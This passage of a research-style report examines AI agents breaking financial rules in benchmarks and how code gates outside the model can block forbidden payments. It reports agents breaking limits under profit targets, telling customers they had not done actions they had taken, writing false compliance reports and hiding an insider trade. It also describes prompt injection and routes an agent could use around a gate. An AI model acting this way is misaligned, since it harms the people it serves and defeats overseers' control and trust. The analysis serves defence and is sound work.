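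In half the sessions, the instructions also told the agent to be conservative and protect its capital, and in the other half to be aggressive and take calculated risks. Aggressive agents had a larger share of their orders rejected than conservative ones: 14.6 percent against 3.2 for Astra, 13.7 against 9.2 for Claude Fable, and 28.8 against 9.0 for Kimi. Astra's conservative figure is low mostly because it placed no orders in 85 percent of those sessions. In the rest, an average of about 21 percent of its orders were rejected. Kimi's rejection rate was still higher in aggressive sessions after accounting for sessions with no orders.

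Rejection rates were also higher in sessions where agents were told that profit was their only goal and that they should push every boundary than in sessions where they were asked for good returns within the rules. The rates for Astra and Claude Fable roughly doubled, to about 14 percent each, and Kimi's rose from 17.6 to 24.7 percent. These sessions used different price histories, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

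An agent can state a rule and break it in the same reply. In one session under the Chinese rules, an older model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote that a price rise from $102.30 to $118.10 was "far exceeding the 10% daily band". It then ordered the sale of all 900 of its shares and said the order complied with every rule. The code rejected the order because the highest permitted price was $112.53.

The agents lacked some relevant information, which could excuse some of the other breaches. They had no memory of earlier decisions, and their prompts left out how many shares they had bought that day, which they needed to know to obey the resale rule. But when Luo and colleagues supplied this information and exact prices in a smaller comparison, the rejection rates barely changed. Astra's rose from 7.7 to 7.8 percent and Claude Fable's from 12.0 to 12.3 percent.

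These rates don't carry over directly to payments, because the researchers designed the market so that its limits would often apply. If an agent recognised all ten listed parties in the invented bank's monthly payments but ignored the rule 8 percent of the time, it would make 0.8 forbidden payments a month on average. That is nearly as many as the bank's screening misses at a threshold of 85.

### A bank assistant in five harnesses

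In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as assistants at a simulated retail bank. The bank's manual had 40 sections, and the 156 test cases covered 11 kinds of rule, from checking a customer's identity to refunding fees. Each model handled every case in five harnesses, for a total of 3,120 episodes.

The bank's tools carried out whatever the agent requested, including forbidden actions. A program then scored what the agent had done, counting violations separately from over-refusals, such as failing to make a refund that the manual allowed.

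| Harness | How it works | Episodes with a violation | Episodes handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | The bank's software runs the checks, then the model lists its actions | 7.4% | 90.5% |
| Tool loop | The model has the full manual and calls one tool at a time | 9.6% | 88.8% |
| Policy by search | As the tool loop, but the model must search for the rules | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| Long memory | As the tool loop, plus eighty harmless entries of customer history | 11.1% | 88.5% |
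| Reviewer | As the tool loop, but the same model, acting as a reviewer, approves each action and message | 6.4% | 92.1% |

The cases closest to sanctions involved transfers. The agent had to screen each payee, and if the screening tool returned a match, it had to hold the transfer, file a report and avoid telling the customer about the match. The agents got all of these cases right in three of the harnesses. They got 98 percent right with the reviewer and 90 percent when they had to search for the policy.

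This is encouraging, but the test left out the hardest step, which is determining whether the payee matches. The screening tool had already done this, so no agent had to judge a name like "Mellat Ins. Co." Each kind of rule also had only about 57 episodes per harness on average, too few to reveal a rare failure. An answer could also be wrong because the agent mentioned the match to the customer, even if it sent no money.

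The reviewer cut violations by a third, from 9.6 to 6.4 percent. Over-refusals stayed about the same, at 1.4 percent compared with 1.6, although Huyut had expected the reviewer to block more legitimate actions. The main drawback was that the models had to process about 1.8 times as much text.

A reviewer may also do worse if it reads the agent's explanation. Luo and colleagues asked four models to judge orders from earlier trading sessions, including 128 that the code had rejected. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of these when it saw only the rules, the account and the order. It approved 19 when it also saw the agent's explanation, but 2 when it was told to check each of the explanation's claims against the account. Neither change had a clear effect on the other three models.

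Some models seemed to benefit more than others from a better harness, though the statistical test for this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. Qwen 3.8 Flash Next handled 82.1 percent of cases correctly when it had to search for the policy and 93.6 percent with a reviewer, which moved it from last place among the four models to first. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best and worst harnesses differed by less than two percentage points.

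Huyut chose mid-sized models that a European or Turkish bank could run on its own computers, and turned off their step-by-step reasoning. Stronger models might do better. Some of the manual's rules were stricter than the laws they were based on, so a violation in this test would not always be illegal.

### Rules the agent has to find

Searching for the policy caused trouble partly because the search often failed. It returned the two sections of the manual that shared the most keywords with the agent's query, and in 111 episodes the agent never received a relevant section. The agent broke a rule in 17.1 percent of those episodes, compared with 10.3 percent of the others. A company can avoid this problem for a sanctions rule by putting the rule's text in the agent's instructions.

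An agent that finds a rule may still break it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open-weight models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule. In one kind of task, a payment had only one of the two signatures it needed. In one version the user stated the rule when assigning the work, and in the other the same rule appeared in an internal document that the task pointed to.

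The agents broke the rule in 4.7 percent of runs when the user had stated it and in 32.2 percent when it was in the document. Adding software instructions to keep going until the task was complete raised the rates to 8.5 and 43.6 percent. With those instructions, 98.3 percent of the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. The agents seem to have treated rules in the document as less binding than the user's orders.

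In these tasks, everyone who could approve an exception was away, so the agent could comply only by stopping. The wholesaler's agent would be in the same position if it asked a sanctions question on Friday afternoon and nobody replied. Telling it to get every invoice paid would make it more likely to pay without an answer.

An agent's earlier decisions can also lead it to break a rule. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 small open-weight models and found that one correct decision in the agent's history could cause a violation in a later case, such as paying a refund that needed a manager's approval. The mistake resembles that of a suppression rule, except that the new case differs from the old one in the relevant detail.

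### Rules the agent miscalculates

The bank assistants did worst on rules that required counting days. Customers could withdraw from a loan within 14 days, starting from the day after they signed. On the simulated date, 26 October 2026, a customer who signed on 12 October could still withdraw, but one who signed on 11 October could not. The agents handled 67 to 71 percent of the withdrawal cases correctly, depending on the harness. They also struggled with a 13-month limit on claims for unauthorised payments, handling 60 to 88 percent of those cases correctly.

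The reviewer used the same model as the agent. It helped with the 13-month limit but made no difference to the 14-day one, probably because it miscounted the days in the same way as the agent.

Several strict-liability rules need calculations of this kind. Rule 105 requires counting business days, and the 50 percent rule requires adding up ownership shares. A model may have to read the ownership documents, but a short program can then add the extracted percentages without error. Huyut recommends ordinary code for date windows and running totals, which places this control outside the model.

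### When obeying costs money or time

An agent can fully understand a rule and still have a reason to break it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models play a purchasing assistant that recommended a supplier of printer toner. A state regulation covered purchases over $1,000 and favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner.

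When the instructions stated the rule as a firm requirement and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models obeyed every time. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 percent for Gemma 4 31B, although five models still obeyed every time.

A fine can backfire if an agent treats it as a price. The researchers assumed a one-in-five chance of a fine, which makes the expected cost of breaking the rule $480. Obeying it costs an extra $2,400, so such an agent will choose the uncertified supplier. When the instructions described a large and likely fine, Gemini went back to obeying every time.

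Across all versions of the rule, the models' average compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent. These averages understate how well the models obey a firm prohibition, because the rule was explicitly not mandatory in a third of the versions.

Deadlines reduced compliance the most. In one test, the instructions mentioned the regulation and the small fine for breaking it, but didn't call the regulation a requirement. An employee then said the purchase was urgent, and every model's compliance fell to 9 percent or less. Adding an order to follow all laws whatever the user asked brought Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100 percent, but the other eleven models stayed at 45 percent or below.

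A payment agent's instructions should state the prohibition flatly and leave out the odds of a penalty. A compliance officer benefits from knowing that public enforcement is rare, but the same information could encourage an agent to treat a violation as a risk worth taking.

Performance targets can lead an agent to break a rule even when nobody suggests it. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, had eight models manage portfolios with a limit on the share they could put into one risky asset. All eight refused when a user asked them to exceed the limit, but two exceeded it in more than 90 percent of their trades when they had a target for returns and no such request.

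In a longer version, the target rose every ten rounds until no permitted trade could reach it. All eight models stayed within the limit for the first ten rounds. In the next ten, they broke it 87.5 percent of the time on average. They never broke it in matched runs where the target stayed the same, so the rising target almost certainly caused the violations.

Agents under pressure also break rules outside trading. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models under pressure to meet performance targets. Depending on the model, they broke ethical, legal or safety constraints in 0 to 62.8 percent of cases, and most models did so in at least a quarter of cases. Some later judged their own actions unethical.

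Milder pressure had little effect on violations in Huyut's bank. When customers were in a hurry and threatened to move their accounts, and the agent's instructions mentioned satisfaction targets, the violation rate rose from 8.8 to 9.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The bank's agents had a less concrete incentive to break rules than the purchasing assistants did.

The wholesaler could accidentally set its agent an impossible target. If it measures the agent by the share of invoices paid on time, and one supplier turns out to be blocked, the agent cannot lawfully reach 100 percent. The company could exclude held payments from the measure, so that holding a payment never counts as a failure.

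### Failures that the records hide

A company that checks only the result of an agent's work may miss steps that the agent skipped. For example, a US bank that wants written confirmation of an error reported by phone must tell the customer so and give an address for sending it. Two agents could file identical disputes even if only one gave the customer this notice. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in banking and five other fields.

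The agents reached the right result in 69.3 percent of 840 runs, but they also followed the required process in only 13.8 percent. About four in five of the runs that reached the right result had therefore broken a process rule. In banking, the agents reached the right result in 94.3 percent of runs and also followed the process in 5.7 percent.

An agent failed a run if it missed any required step, however minor, and some steps came from company procedures instead of the law. A language model judged many of the requirements. In a check of 120 runs, a human expert agreed with 83 of the model's 87 failing verdicts, although the researchers had used the same runs to refine the judge.

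A sanctions violation depends on the payment itself, so skipping a notice would not make a lawful payment a violation. Process still matters for related duties such as reporting. If a firm blocks a payment correctly but reports it late, an outcome check would show only that the money is frozen, not that the report was late.

Reading the conversation can be even more misleading than checking the result. In 26 percent of the violations in Huyut's bank, the agent told the customer it had not done something it had just done. Typically, it processed a loan withdrawal after the deadline. When the customer then asked for an exception, it replied that the period had expired and it could not help, so anyone reading only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal.

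The pipeline harness had the highest rate of such denials, at 41 percent of its violations. In that harness, the model listed its actions and then wrote its message to the customer in the same reply. In several cases it corrected its date calculation partway through the message, after it had already listed the withdrawal. The experiment may have prompted some of the denials, because the customer's second message was scripted and assumed that the agent had refused.

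Agents can also hide a violation from the person they work for. Okamoto and colleagues describe an early example from *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023). GPT-4, acting as a trading agent under pressure from a manager, made an illegal insider trade and then hid its reasoning in its report. Strong prohibitions in its instructions made deception less common but did not stop it entirely.

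Newer agents give false reports too. Lee and colleagues had a language model examine the agents' final reports after 178 violations in their office tasks. In 60 of those reports, the agent claimed to have complied with the rule. The purchasing assistants were much more open, and 96 percent of their violations came with an explanation that mentioned the regulation. An agent's report is therefore useful evidence when it admits a violation, but poor evidence that none occurred. The wholesaler should compare the agent's reports with the bank's payment records.

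### What stronger models improve

Stronger models are much better at applying a clear limit in ordinary conditions. Across the explicit numerical rules that Ling and colleagues tested, GLM-5 broke the rule in 2.7 percent of its actions, GPT-5.4 in 3.5 percent, and the small Qwen2.5-7B in 54.6 percent. Stronger models also follow procedures more completely, but they still usually fail. In the customer-service tasks, GPT-4o-mini got both the result and the process right 2.5 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 20.8 percent.

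Better models will probably make fewer calculation errors as well. Huyut thinks reasoning might close the gap on dates, and an agent that can run code can use it to count days. But the models in the simulated market used a high reasoning setting and still broke the market's rules in 8 to 12 percent of their orders. Luo and colleagues do not separate miscalculations from other causes, so it is unclear how many of those breaches better arithmetic would prevent.

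Failed searches depend more on the harness than on the model, because no model can apply a rule it has not seen. Models vary widely in how they treat a rule they have read. When told to keep going, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0 percent of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7 percent.

Model capability helped least when no lawful trade could meet the target. In that situation, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, which had done very well on ordinary numerical rules, broke the portfolio limit in 100 and 90 percent of their actions, respectively. Both still refused to pay less than the minimum wage in a similar test. Ling and colleagues did not test the newest models, but results from the simulated market suggest that the problem persists, since Astra, Claude Fable and Kimi all had more orders rejected when told to maximise profit.

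In the office tasks, the six models that broke the fewest rules usually admitted their violations. Among the purchasing assistants, however, two of the four most compliant models were the most likely to break the regulation without mentioning it.

How well a model obeys rules in one setting does not reliably predict how well it will obey them in another. gpt-oss-120b broke nearly nine in ten document rules, but it was among the most obedient purchasing assistants and followed the environmental regulation every time the instructions stated it as a requirement. Okamoto and colleagues found that neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of model training predicted which models would comply.

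## Blocking forbidden actions outside the model

In the simulated stock market, the agents' forbidden orders did no damage because ordinary code rejected them. The wholesaler can similarly protect its payments with an action gate, which is code outside the model that checks each proposed tool call and executes it only if the rules allow it. For any rule the gate covers, compliance depends on whether the gate encodes the rule correctly and has the right facts, not on the agent's willingness to obey.

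### From tool call to payment

When the agent writes a tool call to pay the parts dealer's $8,400 invoice, the harness passes it to the gate instead of the bank. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a hook that runs before every tool call and makes the tool wait for a decision. Several agent frameworks, including LangChain and Claude Code, already have such a hook. Because the hook is part of the framework, text that tricks the model into requesting a payment does not get the payment past the check.

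The gate then collects the facts the rule depends on. It should take them from the supplier records, the sanctions data and the payment ledger, and ignore what the agent writes about them. If the agent writes that compliance has approved the supplier, the gate checks the compliance department's records for that approval.

After applying the rule, the gate sends the payment to the bank, refuses it, or holds it for a person to review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human review for actions that are lawful but have serious consequences, and a record of every decision, including refusals. For sanctions, a hold is most useful when the facts are in doubt, such as when a payee's name resembles a listed one. If the gate refuses a payment, it returns an error that names the rule, and the agent can move on to the next invoice.

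*ToolFence* (2026) gives an example in which a user has authorised one payment of $100 to a company called BillPay, but the data the agent reads contains a different payee, Mallory. When the agent tries to pay Mallory, the gate compares the payee with the authorised one and denies the call, which does not require a language model.

### What a guarantee requires

A gate can guarantee that the agent follows a rule only if every route to the money passes through it. An agent that can run commands might find the company's bank login and pay without using the "send payment" tool. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a check on tool calls may not cover everything a tool does once it runs. The simplest remedy is to give the bank credentials only to the gate. The gate also has to check less obvious ways of moving money, such as issuing a refund or changing the account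 number on a scheduled payment.

The agent must also be unable to alter the gate, its data or the payment after the check. If a tool call identifies the payee only as "supplier 1042" and the agent can edit supplier records, the agent could pass the check with one account number and then substitute another. The survey describes ZTAC, a system that identifies the actual target before deciding whether to allow an operation, then confirms that the operation reaches that target. A payment gate can do this by reading the account number once and sending that number directly to the bank.

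The facts can also change after the check, as when the UK sanctioned Okko's owner after Apple's subsidiary had sent its instruction, so the gate has to check again just before the money leaves.

Finally, any failure must block the payment. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested gates that did the opposite. If a gate crashed, the harness recorded the error and let the call go ahead, so that a bug would not block legitimate requests. In a payment system with this design, the agent could pay anyone while the sanctions data was unavailable.

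A rule's wording can create the same weakness even when nothing crashes. "Refuse if the payee is blocked" and "pay only if the records show that the payee is clear" have the same effect when the records are complete. But if the parts dealer has no ownership record, the gate pays under the first wording and stops under the second. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns written policies into gates and favours the second wording for rules about approval and authorisation.

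### Which rules a gate can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a violation. Such a monitor has a record of the program's past steps but no information about what the program will do next or would have done in other circumstances.

This limits the monitor to policies that can be judged from a single run of the program. Write P(r) for "run r obeys the policy", r[..i] for the first i steps of that run, and r + s for run r followed by further steps s. The policy must also satisfy two conditions:

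if P(r) is false, then P(r[..i]) is false for some i

if P(r) is false and r is finite, then P(r + s) is false for every s

The first condition ensures that every violation shows up after a finite number of steps, and the second ensures that nothing later can undo it. Computer scientists call a policy that meets all these requirements a safety property. Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, and noted that it cannot enforce some of those.

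| Rule | Can a gate enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Never pay a listed wallet address | Yes |
| Never pay more than $50,000 in a day | Yes, if it keeps a running total |
| Never buy shares in an offering after a short sale that Rule 105 covers | Yes, if it remembers past trades |
| Report a blocked payment within ten business days | No, but it can detect a missed deadline |
| Pay every lawful invoice eventually | No |
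| Never trade on inside information | No, but it can enforce a stricter rule |

A requirement to pay every lawful invoice eventually isn't a safety property, because an agent that has left an invoice unpaid for a year could still pay it tomorrow. Adding a deadline makes it one, since a missed deadline is a definite violation. But a gate can't prevent that violation by stopping the agent, because time keeps passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin et al., 2012) refined the theory by separating events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The wholesaler therefore needs a gate that stops the payment and something else that files the report by OFAC's deadline.

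Insider trading is harder to block because it depends on how information influenced a trade. Schneider points out that whether information flows from one place to another depends partly on what would have happened in other possible runs. An agent that bought shares after reading a confidential merger document might have bought them anyway. A gate could instead ban any purchase of those shares once the agent has opened the document, much like Schneider's example of a ban on sending messages after reading a file. This would prevent the misuse but also stop some lawful trades.

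A gate that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original one. In the extreme case, a gate that refuses every payment enforces every prohibition on paying. Schneider also shows that monitors can be combined. If one gate checks the sanctions list, another checks ownership and a third checks spending, a payment that passes all three obeys all three rules, so a company can build and test each check separately.

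### An existing legal duty to have a gate

US stockbrokers already have to run gates of this kind. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. It applies to brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange or a similar trading system, including those that give customers access (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, 2010).

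The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires controls that reject an order if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders with unreasonable prices or sizes and orders that look like accidental duplicates. Other controls must stop an order if it hasn't met the legal requirements that apply before it is placed, or if the customer may not trade the security. Only people and accounts the broker has approved may use the trading system.

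These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't switch off a limit that its trading software keeps hitting. A broker may hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is a registered broker or dealer and is better placed to perform them, but the original broker remains responsible. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

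The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed", the same standard that New York's Part 504 applies to sanctions filters. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) argues that a language-model filter that stopped 99.9 percent of forbidden trades would fail the rule's exclusive-control test because it could not guarantee compliance. The rule's text doesn't support this, because exclusive control concerns who runs the controls, not how often they succeed. The rule has not prevented every disaster. In 2012, almost two years after the SEC adopted it, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes because of a faulty algorithm.

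### A payment gate line by line

The following pseudocode shows a gate the wholesaler could place between its agent and the bank. A line marked "exact" gives the correct answer for the data it receives. A line marked "estimate" can give a wrong answer even if the software works perfectly.

```
on any error: HOLD                                      exact
payee = supplier_record(call.supplier_id)               exact
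if payee is missing: HOLD                               exact
if age(sanctions_list) > 24 hours: HOLD                 exact
if payee.id_number in listed_numbers: REFUSE            exact
if name_score(payee.name, sanctions_list) >= 85: HOLD   estimate
owners = ownership_record(payee)                        estimate
if owners is missing or over 90 days old: HOLD          exact
if blocked_share(owners) >= 50%: REFUSE                 exact
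if paid_today + call.amount > $50,000: HOLD             exact
reserve call.amount, then PAY payee.account             exact
```

For the parts dealer, the list is a few hours old and contains neither the company's registration number nor a name like its own. But an ownership record from last month shows that a blocked person owns 60 percent of the dealer, so the gate refuses the payment. If that person had bought the stake last week, the record would still show the previous owner, and the gate would make a forbidden payment even though every line of its code ran correctly.

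Most of the lines are exact, but the two that identify the payee and its owners are estimates. The name check uses fuzzy matching, which makes errors. "Mellat Ins. Co." scored 75 out of 100 on edit distance after normalisation, so a gate using that method would not hold a payment to the sanctioned insurer. The ownership calculation adds the shares correctly, but the shares come from a record that may be wrong.

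Even the exact lines may check less than the company needs. The freshness check measures the age of the list file, but a recent file can still be incomplete, as Bank of America's was for about five weeks in 2023. The wholesaler could reduce this risk by comparing its copy with OFAC's published list every day. With a 24-hour limit, the agent could also pay someone for up to a day after they are listed.

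The spending limit caps how much money the agent can send when another check fails. It doesn't enforce sanctions law, since a payment of any size can be a violation. The gate has to reserve each payment's amount against the limit before paying, because two payments may arrive at once. If the wholesaler has already paid $30,000 today, two simultaneous payments of $15,000 could each pass the check against the $50,000 limit and bring the total to $60,000. ToolFence handles a similar problem by reserving one use of a permission before sending the call and returning it only after verifying that the call was not executed.

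### Turning written rules into gates

A programmer can write a gate like this by hand. *Reason Less, Verify More* used four hand-written gates for an airline's customer-service agent, each a fixed function of the tool's name, its inputs and the current database. One gate, which checked whether a customer could cancel a booking, accounted for most of the improvement in completed tasks. Hand-written gates are easy to inspect, but someone has to update them whenever the policy changes.

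Several research groups have therefore tried to automate the work or added a language model to make decisions that fixed rules can't. NOMOS uses a language model to write rules before the agent starts work. *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (Hsia, Yu and Jiang, 2026) uses a model to translate laws into constraints for a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true at once. Rashie's Lean-Agent Protocol requires a computer-checked proof before each action. *FinHarness* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed risk scores with a language model that judges each action.

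| Approach | What makes the decision | Main measured result | What remains untested or unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written gates | Fixed code | Completed airline tasks rose from 29.6% to 42.0% | Keeping many rules up to date |
| NOMOS | Fixed code using compiled rules | Airline policy violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of changes | Clauses that never become rules |
| Solver-based encoding | A solver | Correct code at the first attempt for 75 of 87 past cases | Live payments |
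| Lean-Agent Protocol | A proof checker | None | Errors in translating the policy |
| FinHarness | Risk scores and a language model | Successful attacks fell from 38.3% to 15.0% | Doubtful actions that still go ahead |

The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Yu, Kim and Choi report the figure for hand-written gates, which is for GPT-4o-mini.

#### NOMOS

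NOMOS splits a policy into clauses, and a language model matches each clause to a condition from a fixed vocabulary. For example, NOMOS turned "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks the flight-change tool when the booking is in basic economy. NOMOS repeats this step five times and keeps the rules that appear in most attempts. Ordinary code then checks whether each rule can work with the available tools.

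This check is necessary because a program will enforce any rule it is given, including a bad one. One retail policy required the agent to identify the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two for looking up customers, until the agent had identified the customer, so the agent could never have done anything. The check repaired or rejected 37 percent of the draft rules for an airline and 13 percent of those for a retailer. In a separate experiment without any checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

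Some rules run as written but misstate the policy they are meant to enforce. A telecom policy told staff to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. NOMOS produced a rule that banned payment requests whenever a bill was overdue, the only time they were appropriate. The researchers found the mistake by running the rule on records of the agent's earlier work. It would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful cases. The wholesaler could test a new gate on last year's payments in the same way.

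The finished gates cut the share of the agent's changes that broke policy from 66.3 to 2.6 percent in the airline test and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent in the retail test. The researchers measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, because the gate's own rules would have hidden its mistakes. The airline agent made a third as many changes as before, but the share of tasks it completed in all three attempts rose from 23 to 37 percent. Retail task completion did not change significantly.

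The size of the improvement depends on how one reads the policy. Many of the original violations occurred when a customer approved several changes with one "yes", while the checker required a new approval for each. If one "yes" is enough, the airline agent's original violation rate drops from 66.3 to 36.8 percent. About half of the remaining retail violations involved two clauses that NOMOS had never turned into rules, an omission that is hard to notice because a missing rule never causes an error.

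Yu, Kim and Choi also tested NOMOS on a simulated bank assistant that faced prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. Without a gate, 46.5 percent of attacks succeeded. With three compiled rules, none of 288 attacks succeeded. One rule allowed payments only to recipients whom the customer had named or who appeared in the account's history, so the agent could still send an injected payment to someone the customer had paid before, and it did so in eight cases.

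That rule is useful against theft, but it would not enforce sanctions, because the wholesaler's agent could still pay a long-standing supplier the day after OFAC listed it. The researchers also wrote the bank's policy themselves and revised it after seeing how it affected ordinary tasks. They have not released the software.

NOMOS, a fixed gate, took about 3 microseconds per decision, while a language model that read the whole conversation before each change made the simulations take 74 percent longer. The two methods completed a similar share of tasks. For instant payments, a fixed gate would leave nearly all of the ten seconds for fetching data and sending the money.

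#### Solvers and proofs

Hsia and colleagues tested their method on 87 penalty cases from Taiwan's financial regulator. In one, an insurer had capital equal to 111.09 percent of its risk-based requirement and had submitted an improvement plan but not carried it out. The researchers gave the solver the law, these facts and the assumption that no penalty was due. The solver found that the three could not all be true, so the insurer had broken the law.

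The solver then looked for the smallest change that would make the insurer compliant, and found that the insurer only had to carry out the plan. But at that level of capital, the encoded law also required a person to be removed and assets to be approved. The case's listed facts include neither, and the system lets the solver choose a value for any unlisted fact, so the solver could assume that both had happened.

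This approach would be dangerous in a payment gate. If the parts dealer's ownership were unknown, the solver could treat it as having no blocked owner and return that the payment could be lawful. A safe gate would instead have the solver search for a violation, and would hold the payment if any possible value of the missing facts made it unlawful.

The language model produced correct code on the first attempt in 75 of the 87 cases. Hsia and colleagues report 100 percent accuracy for finding compliant changes, compared with 33 percent for a language model alone, but they measured accuracy against the solver's own answers. When the code failed to show a violation in a past case, the system rewrote the code until it did. This works when a regulator has already decided the case, but a new payment has no known answer to check the code against.

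Rashie's protocol uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. An AI system first translates a policy into Lean. For example, the policy might ban trades worth more than 10 percent of the firm's available daily capital. When an agent proposes a trade, software inserts the amount and the available capital, and Lean checks whether the trade satisfies the rule. The system blocks any trade that Lean can't prove compliant.

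Rashie claims that this gives "cryptographic-level compliance certainty", but reports no tests of the protocol. The quoted speed of 5 microseconds comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for access permissions. Rashie accepts that the translation from English is the weakest point. The proposed first step is a trial that compares Lean's verdicts with those of human compliance reviewers without blocking anything, which would measure the most important error rate.

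A proof adds little for a simple limit, since one line of ordinary code can compare two numbers just as reliably. Proofs are more useful when many rules interact. Amazon used Lean to prove that a rule forbidding an action in Cedar always overrides a rule permitting it, whatever order the software reads them in. A similar proof could show that no combination of the wholesaler's rules lets a payment skip the sanctions check.

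#### FinHarness

FinHarness is designed to catch suspicious behaviour that no single rule describes. It scores each proposed tool call on features such as the amount, the permissions it needs and whether the agent skipped an earlier check, and adds up the last five scores. In one example, five steps each looked harmless with a score of 0.22, but their sum of 1.10 exceeded the limit of 1.0. FinHarness then sent the fifth step to a stronger language model for review.

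Jia and colleagues tested it on 107 attacks and 107 legitimate requests in simulated finance work, running each case once with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Successful attacks fell from 41 to 16, and approved legitimate requests fell only from 44 to 42. When the stronger model reviewed every step, nine attacks succeeded and the agent approved 40 legitimate requests.

Sixteen successful attacks out of 107 is far too many for a sanctions control. In addition, FinHarness blocks an action only if the reviewing model calls it unsafe. If the verdict is "uncertain", the agent receives the evidence and may still go ahead. The wholesaler could use such a system to find payments that a person should review, but it would need a fixed gate to enforce the prohibition.

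### What a proof leaves out

A proof that a payment is allowed starts from a rule in code and a set of recorded facts. The law applies to the actual payment even if the records are wrong, so the proof shows that the payment is legal only if the code matches the law and the records are accurate. A computer can check each step of the proof, but not whether a recorded fact is true, such as whether a share register in another country is up to date.

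A gate with a perfectly encoded ownership rule would still have approved the payments to Okko, because the data that Apple's subsidiary had bought did not show the change of owner. The gate could even have produced a valid proof that, according to its records, no blocked person owned Okko.

A gate therefore stops only some forbidden payments. Suppose a firm's agent receives 100 invoices from blocked companies, and the firm's data correctly identifies 90 of them. If the agent ignores the rule 8 percent of the time, it would pay about 7 of those 90, plus the 10 that the data misses. A perfect gate would stop the 7 but let the 10 through. The firm would need better data to reduce violations further.

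Parts of the law are also hard to encode exactly. A program can add up shares exactly, but it can't determine whether a sanctioned person has kept an interest in property below the 50 percent threshold, as Kerimov had in the GVA Capital case. UK law has a further test of whether someone controls a company, which a program can't determine either, since control may depend on private agreements or family ties.

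The wholesaler can still make a narrower, testable promise that the agent cannot pay a company whose record shows that blocked persons own half of it, provided the gate meets its conditions. Instructions to a language model can't support that promise, because an agent sometimes breaks rules it has read. If the gate recorded every fact it used, an investigator could also tell whether a forbidden payment resulted from bad data, a bad rule or a route around the gate.

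### Lawful payments and licences

In the NOMOS tests, the harm from over-refusal varied between jobs. Without any attacks, the simulated bank assistant completed 79.2 percent of its tasks without the gate and 70.8 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. For an assistant in the messaging service Slack, the gate reduced completion from 90.5 to 14.3 percent. Many of its normal tasks involved opening links or writing to people it found in messages, and the gate refused those actions because the user had not named the link or person.

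Paying invoices has the same problem. In one of the bank tasks, a customer asked the agent to pay a bill, and the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill. The gate refused the payment because it could not distinguish a real account number in a document from a fraudulent one. Most of the wholesaler's invoices would look like this. A better rule would allow payments to accounts that a person has already approved in the supplier records and hold payments to new suppliers. Sanctions checks would still have to cover both.

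Stricter guards can also make an agent nearly useless. Jia and colleagues adapted two other systems, one of which let through one of the 107 attacks and the other three. With either system, the agent approved nine of 107 legitimate requests. A sanctions gate can be much more selective if it refuses a payment only when an exact check finds a match, and holds the payment when an estimate raises a doubt.

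Even when a payee exactly matches an entry on the sanctions list, a licence may permit the payment. Suppose OFAC lists a supplier but issues a general licence that lets customers pay it until 30 November to wind down contracts signed before 1 October. The pseudocode gate would refuse all of these payments because it has no exception for licences. Code can check the payment and contract dates exactly, but deciding whether an invoice is part of winding down the contract requires judgement, and a language model's answer would be another estimate.

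It is safer to hold the payment until a compliance officer creates a licence record that specifies the payee, the invoice, the maximum amount and an expiry date. The gate can check all four exactly, and the agent must not be able to create or edit the record.

Each approval should also work only once. In one NOMOS test, a customer approved a flight booking, but the attempt failed because of a data error. When the agent tried again without asking, the gate blocked it because the first attempt had used up the approval. This can annoy customers, but it is useful for payments because a bank connection can fail after the money has left. A person should check what happened to the first payment before the agent sends another.

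## Evasion by outsiders and by the agent's own retries

A blocked supplier that wants its money can attack the wholesaler's payment system in three ways. It can hide behind a company that does not appear in the sanctions data. It can put misleading text in an invoice so that the language model requests a payment it should not. Or it can get the model to pass false details to the action gate, the code that checks each payment before it goes out.

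These attacks need different defences, because a gate that remains effective when the model is deceived can still approve a payment to a front company. Even without an attacker, a forbidden payment can go through if the agent changes a refused request and tries again.

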